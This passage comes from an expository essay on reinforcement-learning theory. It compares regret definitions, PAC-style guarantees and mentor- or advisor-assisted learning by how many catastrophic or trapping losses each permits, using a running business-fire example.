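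Asheim and Ekeland point out that there is often no best policy under the mixed criterion. The faulty wiring, which lowers the wage to 0.99 until the agent spends 300 on a repair, shows why. At γ = 0.99, waiting always increases the discounted part, because the repair costs 300 and all the wages it would add are worth only 1. The long-run part is the same whenever the repair happens, as long as it happens eventually. With a = 0.1, repairing on day 800 is better than never repairing, but day 900 is better than day 800, and every further delay is better still. An average-reward agent, by contrast, is indifferent to the delay.

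The criterion is also inconsistent over time. Suppose that on day 1,000 the agent must pay 300 or lose its wage for good. On day 0, the agent plans to pay, because paying would lower W by 0.0001 and losing the wage would lower it by 0.1. On day 1,000, it refuses, because paying would now lower W by 2.7 and losing the wage would lower it by 1. Asheim and Ekeland explain that each date gains weight in the discounted part as it approaches, while the weight of the infinite future stays the same. They also cite Jackson and Yariv, who showed in 2014 that any way of combining the preferences of people with different discount rates is inconsistent over time if it respects unanimous preferences and gives no one person control.

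Asheim and Ekeland respond by treating the generations as players in a game, each taking into account what later ones will do. In a standard growth model that starts with highly productive capital, the weight on the infinite future leaves the outcome the same as under plain discounting. With a natural resource that regrows slowly, that weight can lead the generations to conserve more.

Another difficulty is that the average of some streams never converges, such as the one with outages from day n! to day 2 × n!. To score these streams, Chichilnisky relies on the Hahn–Banach theorem, which guarantees that a suitable extension of the long-run measure exists but gives no formula for it.

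*Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* describes another class of criteria that satisfy both of her no-dictatorship axioms. In this class, present welfare counts only if the future is better off. A fire today would count because better days follow it, but the agent's present wage would not count if a trap lay ahead.

### Punishment in repeated games

Repeated games give another way to test the two criteria. In these games, the same players meet repeatedly and can punish each other for past behaviour. Chichilnisky notes that the theory often uses the long-run average, which game theorists call the limit of means. Under this criterion, a player who carries out a punishment that ends bears a finite loss.

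Suppose firms A and B each earn 1 a day as long as neither undercuts the other. If B undercuts, A is supposed to start a ten-day price war, which costs A 5 a day, and afterwards both return to normal. Under the limit of means, the war doesn't lower A's payoff, so A has no reason to back down and B should believe the threat. This would be true even if the war cost A a billion, a loss no actual firm would ignore.

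B's calculation is just as odd. Neither the gain from undercutting once nor the loss from one price war changes B's average. The threat of a price war matters only if B would keep undercutting forever, and then it deters B if each war costs B more than each round of undercutting earns.

Under discounting with γ = 0.99, the war costs A 47.8. If everything returns to normal whether or not A fights, A is better off backing down, so the threat to B is not credible. It becomes credible if A receives a reward for fighting, such as an extra 0.53 a day from B's earnings after the war. At γ = 0.9999, 0.005 a day is enough, and the amount needed falls towards zero as γ approaches 1. The other players could instead threaten A with the loss of its wage from the next day on, which is worth 99 at γ = 0.99. But if the war cost A 1,000 on its first day, A would not fight even to keep its own wage and receive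 all B's future wages as well.

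## How much catastrophic loss does a good regret bound allow?

A learner may start fires before it knows what causes them. In the average-reward setting, its regret after T steps is

T × g* − (r_0 + r_1 + … + r_{T−1}),

where g* is the optimal gain. If the best policy earns 1 a day, a learner that always does the same has a regret of 0. One fire raises the regret to 1,000 for good, but after a million days that is only 0.001 per step.

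Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, so that regret per step goes to zero. Sublinear regret guarantees only that the learner reaches the optimal gain. A learner could have a fire on every square-numbered day forever and its regret could still be sublinear, because the fires add only about 1,000√T to the regret by day T.

Sublinear regret can even require a fire. If accepting a fire permanently raises the reward from 1 to 1.01 a day, the optimal gain is 1.01, and a learner that refuses accumulates 0.01 of regret a day forever. Fires that no policy can prevent don't add to regret. If the best policy has a fire every 10,000 days, the optimal gain g* is 0.9, and a learner that has fires at the same rate has no regret on average.

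### A bound as an allowance

Suppose a theorem guarantees that a learner's regret, measured in days' wages, never exceeds 10√T. We can then read 10√T as the largest loss from fires that the guarantee allows.

| Steps | Regret allowed | Fires allowed | Regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 100 | 0.001 |
| 10 billion | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.0001 |

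The regret per step falls towards zero while the number of fires grows without limit. For a controller that acts once a second, 100 million steps take a little over three years, so 100 fires in that time would be about one every 12 days.

The bound rules out some disasters, since a learner that satisfies it can't lose a billion at once before step 10^16. But no theorem can guarantee 10√T regret regardless of how large the loss from the fire is. The coefficient of √T depends on how much the learner can lose in its MDP, and the theorems assume a limit on that loss.

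### What one wrong action can cost

Most of these theorems assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the MDP is communicating, so the agent can get from every state to every other. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) measure how long this takes by the diameter, D. D is the average time the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that time is longest. They consider a finite diameter necessary for interesting bounds, because a learner that explores may end up in a "bad part" of the MDP and need up to D steps to get back.

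Suppose a business is either open or closed. While it is open, the careful action earns 1 and keeps it open, and the careless action earns 0 and starts a fire that closes it. While closed, it earns nothing and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reopening each day. It stays closed for 1,000 days on average, so D is 1,000.

The Bellman gap of an action is what the action costs in the long run, compared with the best action in the same state:

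Δ(s, a) = g* + h*(s) − r(s, a) − (expected h* of the next state),

where h* is the optimal bias. In the example, the optimal gain is 1, the open state has a bias of 0 and the closed state has a bias of −1,000. The careful action has a gap of 1 + 0 − 1 − 0 = 0, and the careless one a gap of 1 + 0 − 0 + 1,000 = 1,001. Waiting while the business is closed has a gap of 0, because there is nothing better to do.

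With rewards between 0 and 1, no gap can exceed 1 plus the span of the bias. The span is at most D, because the agent could travel from the worst state to the best one in at most D steps on average, losing at most 1 per step. A single wrong action therefore loses at most 1 + D, which is exactly what the careless action loses.

Boone and Gaujal measure a learner by its pseudo-regret, the sum of the Bellman gaps of the actions it takes. In this sum, the biases cancel except at the first and last states, as in Wang and Si's argument about the transient value. The expected pseudo-regret therefore differs from the expected regret by at most the span of the bias, however long the learner runs.

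The two measures count the loss at different times. Pseudo-regret rises by 1,001 on the day of the fire, while ordinary regret rises by 1 that day and by 1 on every day the business stays closed. Pseudo-regret also excludes luck. If the careless action earned the usual wage and had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting the fire, its gap would be 1 each time it was taken, whether or not a fire broke out.

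Under these assumptions, a catastrophe can only be a long recovery. To include a loss of 1,000 on a single day, we have to rescale the rewards. Jaksch and colleagues note that their bounds are then multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest reward. With the fire, rewards range from −999 to 1, so a bound of 10√T for rewards between 0 and 1 becomes 10,000√T. Over 100 million steps, this allows a loss of 100 million, or 100,000 fires, which would cancel the whole wage. If each fire caused a loss of a billion, the bound would still allow 100,000 fires, because it grows in proportion to the loss.

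### How large are the proven bounds?

The algorithm that Jaksch and colleagues proposed, UCRL2, set the pattern for most later ones. It keeps a set of models that fit its observations so far and acts as if the most favourable of them were true. This principle, called optimism, makes the learner try actions whose effects it doesn't know, because they might turn out well. It also makes the learner try the careless action. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

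34 × D × S × √(A × T × ln(T/δ)),

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For the business with two states and two actions, and δ = 0.05, this is more than T until about step 270 billion. With rewards between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed T in any case. The bound therefore tells the owner nothing for about 740 million years, during which the business might earn nothing at all.

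If one policy is better than the rest by a fixed margin, UCRL2's expected regret eventually grows only with the logarithm of T. A regret bound of 1,000 × ln T would allow 18 fires in 100 million steps and 23 in 10 billion. The proven coefficient is again much larger than 1,000, since it contains D² and S².

Jaksch and colleagues also proved that, for any learner, some MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D forces an expected regret of at least 0.015√(DSAT) over T steps, provided that these numbers are large enough. In *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) raised the coefficient to 0.0200 under moderate conditions and to 0.0291 under stricter ones. With the 0.0200 coefficient, any learner has an expected regret of at least 126,000 over 100 million steps on some MDP with 40 states, 10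 actions and a diameter of up to 1,000.

That is as much loss as 126 fires would cause, but the MDPs in the proof contain nothing like a fire. Shihab and colleagues use pairs of states, with a reward of 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. The actions that might lead from bad to good all have the same chance of doing so, except for one with a slightly better chance, which the learner has to find. Here the chances are about 0.2014 and 0.2039 per cent, and each wrong choice loses about 0.006. The proof shows that learning requires some loss, but not that the loss has to come in large amounts.

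The best current bounds grow like √(span × S × A × T), ignoring constants and logarithms, where the span is that of the optimal bias. Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, gave the first algorithm that achieves this rate with a manageable amount of computation, and it does not need the span as an input. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, point out that its guarantee reaches the optimal rate only after about span^10 × S^40 × A^20 steps, or about 10^48 for the two-state business. Their algorithm needs about span² × S³ × A steps, or 16 million for the same business.

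Zamir and colleagues also show how much the regret bound worsens when the learner doesn't know how long recovery can take. Besides the part that grows with √T, a regret bound contains terms that hardly grow with T. These terms can be as small as span × S² × A if the learner knows the span, but no algorithm can get them below span² × S × A if it doesn't. For the business, leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 8,000 (about 8 fires) with the span known and 4 million (about 4,000 fires) without. In a deterministic MDP, where each action always leads to the same next state, these terms are almost all that is left, so the number of fires the bound allows practically stops growing.

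The new rate also treats two losses of the same size differently. An outage of 1,000 days gives a span of 1,000, which multiplies the bound by about 32, the square root of 1,000, while a loss of 1,000 on one day multiplies it by 1,000 because of the rescaling. The difference makes sense because the outage can happen at most once every 1,000 days, but a careless agent could suffer the one-day loss every day.

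All these results require that the agent can recover. Traps can make sublinear regret impossible, and even an unreachable state causes difficulties if the learner doesn't know it is unreachable. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves that in MDPs with such states, no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret without first suffering linear regret for a number of steps exponential in the parameters of the MDP.

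### What the total hides

A regret of 100,000 over 100 million steps may come from 100 fires or from losing 0.001 at every step. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, observe that regret does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones. When an algorithm chooses drugs, for example, a few severe complications may add up to the same regret as many minor side effects. Dann et al. add that an algorithm with an optimal regret bound could still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment.

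They also prove that a learner can't avoid this by permanently giving up bad actions. Suppose it chooses repeatedly between two actions with unknown success rates, and after some number of trials it never tries the second again. If the second action is better, there is some chance that early bad luck makes the learner abandon it. It then loses a fixed amount per step forever, so its expected regret is linear. To have sublinear expected regret whatever the success rates, it must try both actions infinitely often. If one of them starts fires, and the learner can never rule out that it is the better one, the learner will keep starting fires forever, though less and less often.

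Expected regret also averages over runs, so a rare disaster can have little effect on it. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) studies bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with random rewards and its choices don't change the state. Some algorithms achieve the lowest possible expected regret, which grows with the logarithm of T. The paper shows that for these algorithms, the chance of a regret greater than x is roughly 1/x, for x up to a fixed share of T. Over a million steps, the chance of a regret greater than 100,000 is then about one in 100,000. If the chance were exactly 1/x, regret beyond the first 1,000 would add only about 7 to the expected regret.

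Such a run usually begins when the best action happens to give poor rewards in its first few trials, so the algorithm rarely tries it again. If the algorithm explores twice as much, this happens less often, and the chance of a regret above x falls to about 1/x², or one in 10 billion for x = 100,000. But it also tries the bad actions about twice as often. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) shows a similar trade-off in MDPs. Its algorithms have a setting that makes very large regret less likely but raises the bound on expected regret.

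### Limiting the number of mistakes and their timing

Dann and colleagues proposed a guarantee that limits the number of mistakes of each size. Their learner attempts a task repeatedly in episodes, each with a fresh start and the same number of steps. An episode is an ε-mistake if the expected reward of the learner's policy is more than ε below the best possible. An older guarantee, PAC ("probably approximately correct"), limits the number of ε-mistakes for one chosen ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. PAC allows the learner to stay ε/2 below the best forever, and many PAC algorithms stop learning once they are within ε of the best.

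Uniform-PAC requires the limit to hold for every ε at once. If the number of ε-mistakes is at most 100 million/ε², the learner can have about 100 episodes with an expected loss of 1,000, about 10,000 with an expected loss of 100, and about a million with an expected loss of 10. These limits hold however long the learner runs. The regret bound of 10√T, by contrast, allows 100 fires in the first 100 million steps and another 900 by step 10 billion. Uniform-PAC also implies, with the same probability, that the learner's policies approach the optimum and that its regret is sublinear.

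Dann and colleagues achieve this with an algorithm called UBEV, which is optimistic like UCRL2 but rules out bad actions sooner. In earlier algorithms, the margin of uncertainty for an action grows with the logarithm of the total time, so every action eventually gets tried again. UBEV's margin depends only on how often it has tried that action, so it can drop an action for good. However, with probability up to δ, it may drop the wrong one, so its expected regret may be linear, as their result on the two actions implies.

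*Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that Uniform-PAC doesn't restrict when mistakes happen, so a learner may still use a terrible policy in some very late round. The paper's own guarantee limits the expected loss in every round, again with probability at least 1 − δ, and the limit shrinks over time, at best at a rate of about 1/√t. If the limit is 100,000/√t, for example, then after round 10,000 the learner can't use a policy that is certain to cause the fire. In round 100 million the limit is 10, so the policy may still have a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing it.

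Optimistic algorithms can't reach this rate, because they still try bad actions late in learning. Algorithms can reach it if they permanently eliminate an action once the data indicate that it's suboptimal. For MDPs, Liu and colleagues eliminate whole policies, starting with every deterministic policy. With 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps per episode, there are 2^50, or about 10^15, deterministic policies. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't computationally efficient.

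Both guarantees limit a policy's expected loss, not its actual losses. A one-in-a-million chance of the fire counts as a loss of 0.001, so a learner may take that chance in a great many episodes before violating either guarantee. Every episode also starts afresh, so after each fire someone has to rebuild the business before the next episode.

### Why bad periods can grow longer

Boone and Gaujal (2023), in *The Regret of Exploration and the Control of Bad Episodes*, also use average reward and a single endless run, and ask how much a learner loses each time it goes back to exploring. UCRL2 and its successors keep a policy for a while, then compute a new one from everything they have observed. The papers call each such period an episode, but "phase" is clearer here because nothing is reset when a new one begins.

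An exploration phase begins when the learner switches from a policy with the best gain from its current state to one that may at some point take a suboptimal action. The regret of exploration, as a function of T, is the highest value that the expected regret over the T steps from that moment keeps returning to as the learner gets older. It therefore measures how badly an experienced learner can still behave, excluding its early mistakes.

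UCRL2 uses a doubling rule, which ends a phase once the learner has taken some action in some state as often during that phase as in all earlier phases combined. Suppose that by step one million a learner has started 50 fires by taking the careless action. If it now adopts a policy that takes this action, it may keep the policy until it has started 50 more. A later phase may bring another 100. The fires still become rarer on average, because the good phases lengthen much faster, but they come in longer and longer series.

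Boone and Gaujal (2025) prove that the doubling rule makes the regret of exploration linear. For any T, the bad phases eventually last longer than T steps, so the learner loses a fixed share of its reward throughout those T steps. The proof covers MDPs in which every policy keeps returning to every state and the learner has to explore forever. It applies to any rule under which the required number of new trials grows without limit, including the rules used by UCRL2 and many of its successors. With slight changes, the argument also covers Boone and Zhang's 2024 algorithm.

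In 2023, Boone and Gaujal suggested ending a phase when the current policy no longer looks good enough under the most favourable plausible model. The learner has to keep rechecking this, which takes a lot of computation, and their proof that the rule works covers only deterministic MDPs. Their newer rule needs only a count of how often the learner has taken each action in each state. A phase that starts at step t ends when one of these counts has grown by a factor of more than 1 + f(t), where f(t) shrinks towards zero. Setting f(t) = 1 for all t would give the doubling rule.

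The experiments use f(t) = √(ln(1+t)/t), or nearly the same formula, which gives about 0.0037 at step one million. After 50 fires, the phase ends once the count passes 50.19, so the 51st fire ends it. The learner then computes a new policy. It might choose the careless action again, but after a short series of bad trials, the bad policy is unlikely to still look best. When the learner has tried an action only a few dozen times, each new trial noticeably narrows the range of plausible values for that action, and the most favourable of them falls. The learner has taken the good actions hundreds of thousands of times, so a few more trials hardly change their estimates.

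With this rule, the regret of exploration grows only with the logarithm of T. The worst-case bound on total regret stays of order DS√(AT ln T), and the bound for a particular MDP grows like ln T × ln ln T instead of ln T. The results on the regret of exploration and on a particular MDP require that small changes in the rewards not change which actions have a gap of zero. Unless the learner knows in advance which transitions are possible, they also require that every action have some chance of leading to every state, a condition few real businesses meet.

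Boone and Gaujal tested both rules on small MDPs:

- In single runs with the doubling rule, an algorithm called KLUCRL had bad periods that grew longer and longer. With the new rule, they were much shorter.
- On a randomly chosen MDP with 5 states and 2 actions, they ran UCRL2, KLUCRL and a third algorithm 256 times each. All three had lower average regret with the new rule.
- On another small MDP, the whole distribution of regret shifted downwards. For UCRL2 and the third algorithm, it also became narrower.
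- On River-Swim, a standard test that is hard to learn, they let the algorithms run for a million steps and looked at the exploration phases after step 100,000. The largest loss after the start of such a phase grew in proportion to T under the doubling rule, and more slowly under the new one.

One of the KLUCRL runs still had a long bad period under the new rule. This is consistent with the theorem, which bounds the average loss after exploration begins but allows occasional long bad periods.

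In the fire example, the new rule mainly changes how far apart the fires are. A business with savings of 10,000 can pay for ten fires in a row but not for 50. If it earns 1 a day, it needs 1,000 days to save for another fire. Spreading the fires out can keep it solvent, although the regret is the same either way. If one fire costs more than the savings, spacing makes no difference because the first fire bankrupts the business.

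## Should regret be measured from the start or from where the agent ends up?

We can measure the agent's regret against the best it could have done from day 0, or against the best it can still do from its current state. If the first fire closes the business for good, regret grows every day by the first measure but stops growing by the second, because nothing the agent could do now would earn anything.

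### Two doors

The Heaven or Hell problem amounts to a choice between two identical doors on day 0. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 every day forever, the other to a room that gives no reward, and neither room has an exit. Wang and Si use this problem to prove that no learner can have sublinear regret in every MDP.

Let p be the probability that the agent opens the left door. The agent gets no reward on day 0, so its expected reward over T steps is p(T−1) if the left door is the good one and (1−p)(T−1) if the right door is. The optimal gain from the start is 1 in both cases. As T grows, regret per step approaches 1−p in the first case and p in the second, and at least one of these is 1/2 or more. An agent that tosses a coin has a worst-case regret of 1/2 per step, which is the lowest possible. An agent that always opens the same door has a worst-case regret of 1 per step.

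A better learning algorithm can't help, because the agent makes its only decision before it has any evidence. Wang and Si attribute the failure to the agent visiting the first state only once, whatever it does. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a variant in which one action gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is, while the other moves it permanently to a state with no reward. The agent could stay in the good state indefinitely, but it still has to choose its first action without evidence.

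We can still distinguish a cautious learner from a reckless one when we measure regret from the start. Suppose the agent knows that the left room gives a reward of 0.9 per step, while the right room gives either 1 or 0. Neither choice guarantees sublinear regret, but the agent's regret is at most 0.1 per step if it goes left and may be 0.9 per step if it goes right.

### Comparing the agent with what it can still achieve

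The other approach recalculates the reference in every state the agent visits. In the average-reward setting, Liu and Su (2021), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, write regret as the sum over all steps of

g*(s_t) − r_t,

where g*(s_t) is the optimal gain from the agent's current state. If the agent can always recover, g* is the same everywhere and the choice of reference makes no difference. A fire that costs 1,000 once adds 1,000 either way. But in the two-door problem, g* drops from 1 to 0 when the agent goes through the wrong door. Its regret is 1 on day 0 and 0 on every later day, for a total of 1. An agent that opens the right door also has a total of 1, because day 0 pays nothing in either case.

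Several discounted definitions also compare the agent with the best it could do from its current state. Let V*(s_t) be the best discounted value available from the agent's state on day t, and let V_t be the expected discounted value of what the agent will do from then on. The gap on day t is V*(s_t) − V_t. The definitions differ mainly in how they summarise these gaps.

The oldest, from Sham Kakade's 2003 thesis, is the sample complexity of exploration. It limits the number of days on which the gap exceeds a chosen ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. It resembles the PAC guarantee for episodes, but it applies to a single endless run. Each day with a gap above ε counts once, so at ε = 1, a fire today counts as one day whether the loss is 1,000 or a billion.

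Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) defines two criteria that depend only on long-run behavior. Both use the gap between the optimal value and the policy's value, measured from the agent's current history. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if this gap goes to zero in every one of them, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time does. The weak version allows infinitely many bad mistakes as long as the share of time they take up goes to zero, but even it can be unachievable under some discount functions.

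The two versions give different results for the avoidable fires on square-numbered days. At γ = 0.99, the gap is at least 1,000 on the day of every fire, so it does not converge to zero and the learner fails the strong test. But each fire adds at most 1,000/(1−γ), or 100,000, to the sum of all the gaps. By day T there have been about √T fires, so the average gap is at most about 100,000/√T, which goes to zero, and the learner passes the weak test.

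He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, define regret as the sum of the gaps over the first T days. Liu and Su's version, which they call γ-regret, uses the rewards the learner actually receives. It is the sum over the first T days of

(1−γ)V*(s_t) − r_t.

The factor 1−γ again puts the discounted value on the scale of a daily wage.

He and colleagues describe the two definitions as equivalent up to a factor of 1−γ, which is fair for a long run. With rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring chance, (1−γ) times the sum of the gaps never differs from γ-regret by more than 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. But the effect of a one-time mistake is also limited, so the two definitions can disagree about it completely. In the two-door problem, He and colleagues' regret is 99 for the wrong door and 0 for the right one. Liu and Su's is 0.99 for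 both, because the reference is 0.99 and the reward is 0 on day 0, and afterwards the reference equals the reward in either room.

### Why move the reference?

Liu and Su object to comparing a learner that has only T steps with a policy that runs forever. In their example, a chain of N states connects two regions. Rewards range from 0 to 1 in the region where the learner starts and from 2 to 3 in the other, and each state in the chain gives a reward of −1.

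Suppose the chain has 1,000 states, and the learner earns 1 per step if it stays and 3 per step once it has crossed. Crossing is better only if the learner has more than 2,000 steps. With 1,500 steps, staying earns as much as any policy could, yet its average-reward regret is 3,000 because the reference is the 3 per step that the learner could eventually earn. At γ = 0.999, the discounted value of staying is 1,000 and that of crossing is about 470, so staying has zero γ-regret. Liu and Su therefore suggest choosing γ to suit the time available. As γ approaches 1, γ-regret approaches average-reward regret with the moving reference.

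The example is a good reason to limit the reference's time horizon, but it doesn't require a new reference in every state. If we compared the learner with the best total any policy could earn in 1,500 steps from the start, staying would again have no regret.

A better reason for the moving reference is that discounting from day 0 gives almost no weight to what the learner does later. If we restart the discounting each day, late behaviour counts as much as early behaviour. A researcher who wants to know whether a learner eventually behaves well therefore needs something like the moving reference.

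The moving reference also makes regret bounds possible in every finite MDP, with or without traps. He and colleagues prove that, with S states and A actions, the regret of their algorithm grows roughly like

√(SAT)/(1−γ)^1.5,

ignoring logarithms and terms that matter less once T is large. This is better than Liu and Su's bound by a factor of 1/(1−γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. He and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case when T and A are large enough.

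On Liu and Su's scale, the bound is √(SAT/(1−γ)). The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), replaces the diameter or the span of the bias in average-reward bounds, because with rewards between 0 and 1, no mistake can lower the discounted value by more than that.

For a problem with three states and two actions, such as the two-door example, the formula gives a regret of about 24,500 over a million steps and 245,000 over 100 million, so regret per step falls from about 0.024 to 0.0024. When regret is measured from the start, the worst case in the same problem is still at least 1/2 per step.

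### The agent in Hell has no regret

Plaut et al. object that these definitions count an agent in Hell as successful. Every action there gives the same reward, so the agent does as well as it can from then on. He et al. acknowledge that, without restarts, an agent may get stuck in bad states within its first few steps, so neither low regret nor low sample complexity is "sufficient to ensure a good policy being learned". They consider this a fundamental limitation of learning in discounted MDPs from a single run.

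A method that leads an agent into traps can also satisfy these definitions, so the problem goes beyond how we describe an unlucky agent. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves the claim in its title for finite and compact classes of arbitrary environments. In the earlier example, one room pays 0.9 and the other pays either 1 or 0. An optimistic agent assumes the second room pays 1 and enters it. If the room pays 0, the agent is stuck there forever but is still asymptotically optimal. An agent that takes the 0.9 is asymptotically optimal too, so the criterion gives no reason to prefer the safer choice.

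Kosoy finds the same weakness in some definitions of regret that divide a run into episodes. These definitions compare the learner in each episode with an agent that has the same past but acts optimally in the current episode. Once the learner has entered a trap, the trap is part of both pasts, so the resulting loss no longer adds to the learner's regret. According to Kosoy, algorithms with sublinear regret for sufficiently general classes of environments eventually try every action and therefore enter every trap they encounter.

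Measuring regret from where the agent ends up suits questions about learning, such as whether the agent now makes good use of its situation. Questions about damage require measuring regret from the start. The two-door problem then rules out any general guarantee of low regret, so the agent needs some information beyond its own experience. Both Kosoy and Plaut et al. let the agent ask for help.

### Bad actions and bad states

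Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state. The mentor follows a fixed policy and, when asked, shows what it would do in the agent's current state. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward over T steps minus the agent's. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, regret is T−1, because neither earns anything on the first step.

They split this regret into two parts by asking what the mentor's action would earn in the agent's state:

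state-based regret = (mentor's reward in the mentor's states) − (reward for the mentor's actions in the agent's states),

action-based regret = (reward for the mentor's actions in the agent's states) − (agent's reward).

Each bracket is an expected total over T steps, and the two parts add up to the regret. In the two-door problem, the action-based part is 0 because opening either door gives no immediate reward, so the entire regret of T−1 is state-based.

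The reverse is true of the lump fire. If the careless action costs 1,000 on the spot and the agent then carries on as before, all 1,000 is action-based. If the careless action instead stops the wage for 500 days, only the first day's lost wage is action-based. The mentor would also earn nothing in the agent's position on the other 499 days, so the wages lost on those days are state-based regret. The split also depends on how we model the fire. If the careless action leads to a burning state in which every action costs 1,000, the loss is state-based.

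A single step away from the mentor's path can lose the agent all its remaining reward, which may be nearly T days' worth. For sublinear regret, the expected number of such steps over the agent's whole life therefore has to shrink as T grows. It isn't enough for them to become rare over time. Plaut and colleagues achieve this with an agent that usually follows an ordinary learning algorithm to predict the mentor's actions. Before acting, the agent looks for an earlier, similar state in which the mentor took the action it now proposes. If it finds none, it asks the mentor. The longer the planned life, the more similar the earlier state has to be.

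This works under two assumptions. The first is that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states. More exactly, copying the action that the mentor would take in another state must change the probabilities of the next state by at most L times the distance between the two states, for some fixed L. For example, if the mentor would safely run a machine at 60 degrees, running it at 60.1 degrees can't be much more dangerous. The second assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, in a sense that depends on how unpredictable the states are. The agent must also be able to measure how similar two states are, but it never needs to see a reward.

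Both the regret and the number of questions then grow like

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

up to constants and logarithms, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. With one dimension this is T^(3/4), so over 100 million steps the agent asks about a million times and has a regret of about a million, or 0.01 per step. With ten dimensions, reaching 0.01 per step would take about 10^44 steps. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They suggest giving the agent some data in advance so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions.

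Action-based regret has a much stronger bound if rewards, as well as transitions, carry over between similar states. Total regret over the agent's whole life then shrinks to zero as T grows. The expected loss from lump fires that the mentor would have avoided therefore shrinks too, whereas a regret bound of 10√T allows it to grow. The agent avoids even recoverable fires because it asks the mentor before doing anything unfamiliar.

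However, the agent is only as safe as its mentor, because the fire adds nothing to regret if the mentor would also have started it.

### Losses that vanish as γ approaches 1

Kosoy also measures regret from the start, but with discounting. Regret is

(1−γ) × (best discounted value from the start − the learner's discounted value).

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does regret. Kosoy then asks whether regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1, allowing a different learner for each γ. The effective horizon has the same role as T in other definitions.

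This limit separates traps from all other losses. An action leads into a trap if it lowers the gain, which is the limit of the normalised value. Any other mistake lowers the normalised value by roughly (1−γ) times a constant, which Kosoy relates to the span of the bias. The fire's contribution to regret therefore goes to zero in the limit, as its effect on the normalised discounted value did, while a trap that ends the wage today adds 1 to the regret at every γ.

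Kosoy's bound is for Bayesian regret, which averages the learner's regret over the models it considers possible, weighted by their initial probabilities. Suppose each of the two doors is equally likely to be the good one, and an agent opens the left door with probability p. Its regret is γ(1−p) if the left door is good and γp if the right door is. The average is γ/2 for every p, so no policy is better than any other, and the regret of every policy approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1.

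Kosoy's agent can escape this by handing a decision to an advisor, who acts in its place while the agent watches. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and must have at least some fixed chance of taking a Blackwell-optimal action. The agent considers a finite number of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and what the advisor would do in it.

The algorithm works in short periods. At the start of each period, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the agent takes the action, because it can't lead into a trap under any of those hypotheses. Otherwise it lets the advisor act. It also discards hypotheses whose probability has become very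 low.

In the two-door example, the advisor opens only the left door under one hypothesis and only the right door under the other. Neither door passes the check, so the agent delegates to the advisor. The advisor opens the good door, and the agent has no regret.

In general, regret falls at least as fast as (1−γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows like 1/(1−γ)^(1/4). The constants grow with the number of hypotheses. The table omits these constants and divides regret by 1−γ to convert it back into days' wages.

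| Effective horizon in days | Normalised regret | Days' wages | Equivalent fires | Delegations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 1 million | 1,000 | 100 |

As with sublinear regret, the number of fires the bound allows grows without limit while the normalised regret goes to zero. The advisor may start some of these fires, because Kosoy requires the advisor to avoid traps but not recoverable losses. An advisor who burns the stock most days and acts optimally on the others still meets this requirement, and the agent would then treat burning the stock as safe.

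Plaut and colleagues' agent only has to match its mentor, while Kosoy's agent can do much better than its advisor. To get this result, Kosoy assumes finitely many states and hypotheses, whereas Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states.

### Quasi-traps

Kosoy uses "quasi-trap" for a mistake that is reversible but causes a large loss, because it works like a trap over short timescales. The 500-day outage is a quasi-trap at γ = 0.99, where the loss is nearly as large as that from a permanent closure. The agent would need an effective horizon much longer than 500 days for the limit to describe its situation.

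Quasi-traps also explain why ordinary regret bounds are so loose. A bound that contains the diameter or the span of the bias depends on the worst mistake the agent could recover from, even if that mistake would be easy to avoid. Kosoy suggests treating quasi-traps with the same kind of caution as traps. The agent would be optimistic where it can find out whether it is wrong without losing much reward, and pessimistic where finding out would lose it a lot. It might try a new supplier, but not a new way of storing petrol. This is a proposal for better bounds rather than a theorem, but it would give the agent a reason to avoid the fire whether or not the damage is permanent.

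### The same losses under each definition

Suppose the best policy earns a reward of 1 a day, γ is 0.99 and T is 10,000 days. In each case, the agent makes one avoidable mistake and otherwise acts as well as it can. The early fire happens on day 0 and the late fire on day 1,000, and each immediately reduces the agent's total reward by 1,000. The outage and the trap stop the daily reward from day 0. Rewards keep their original scale.

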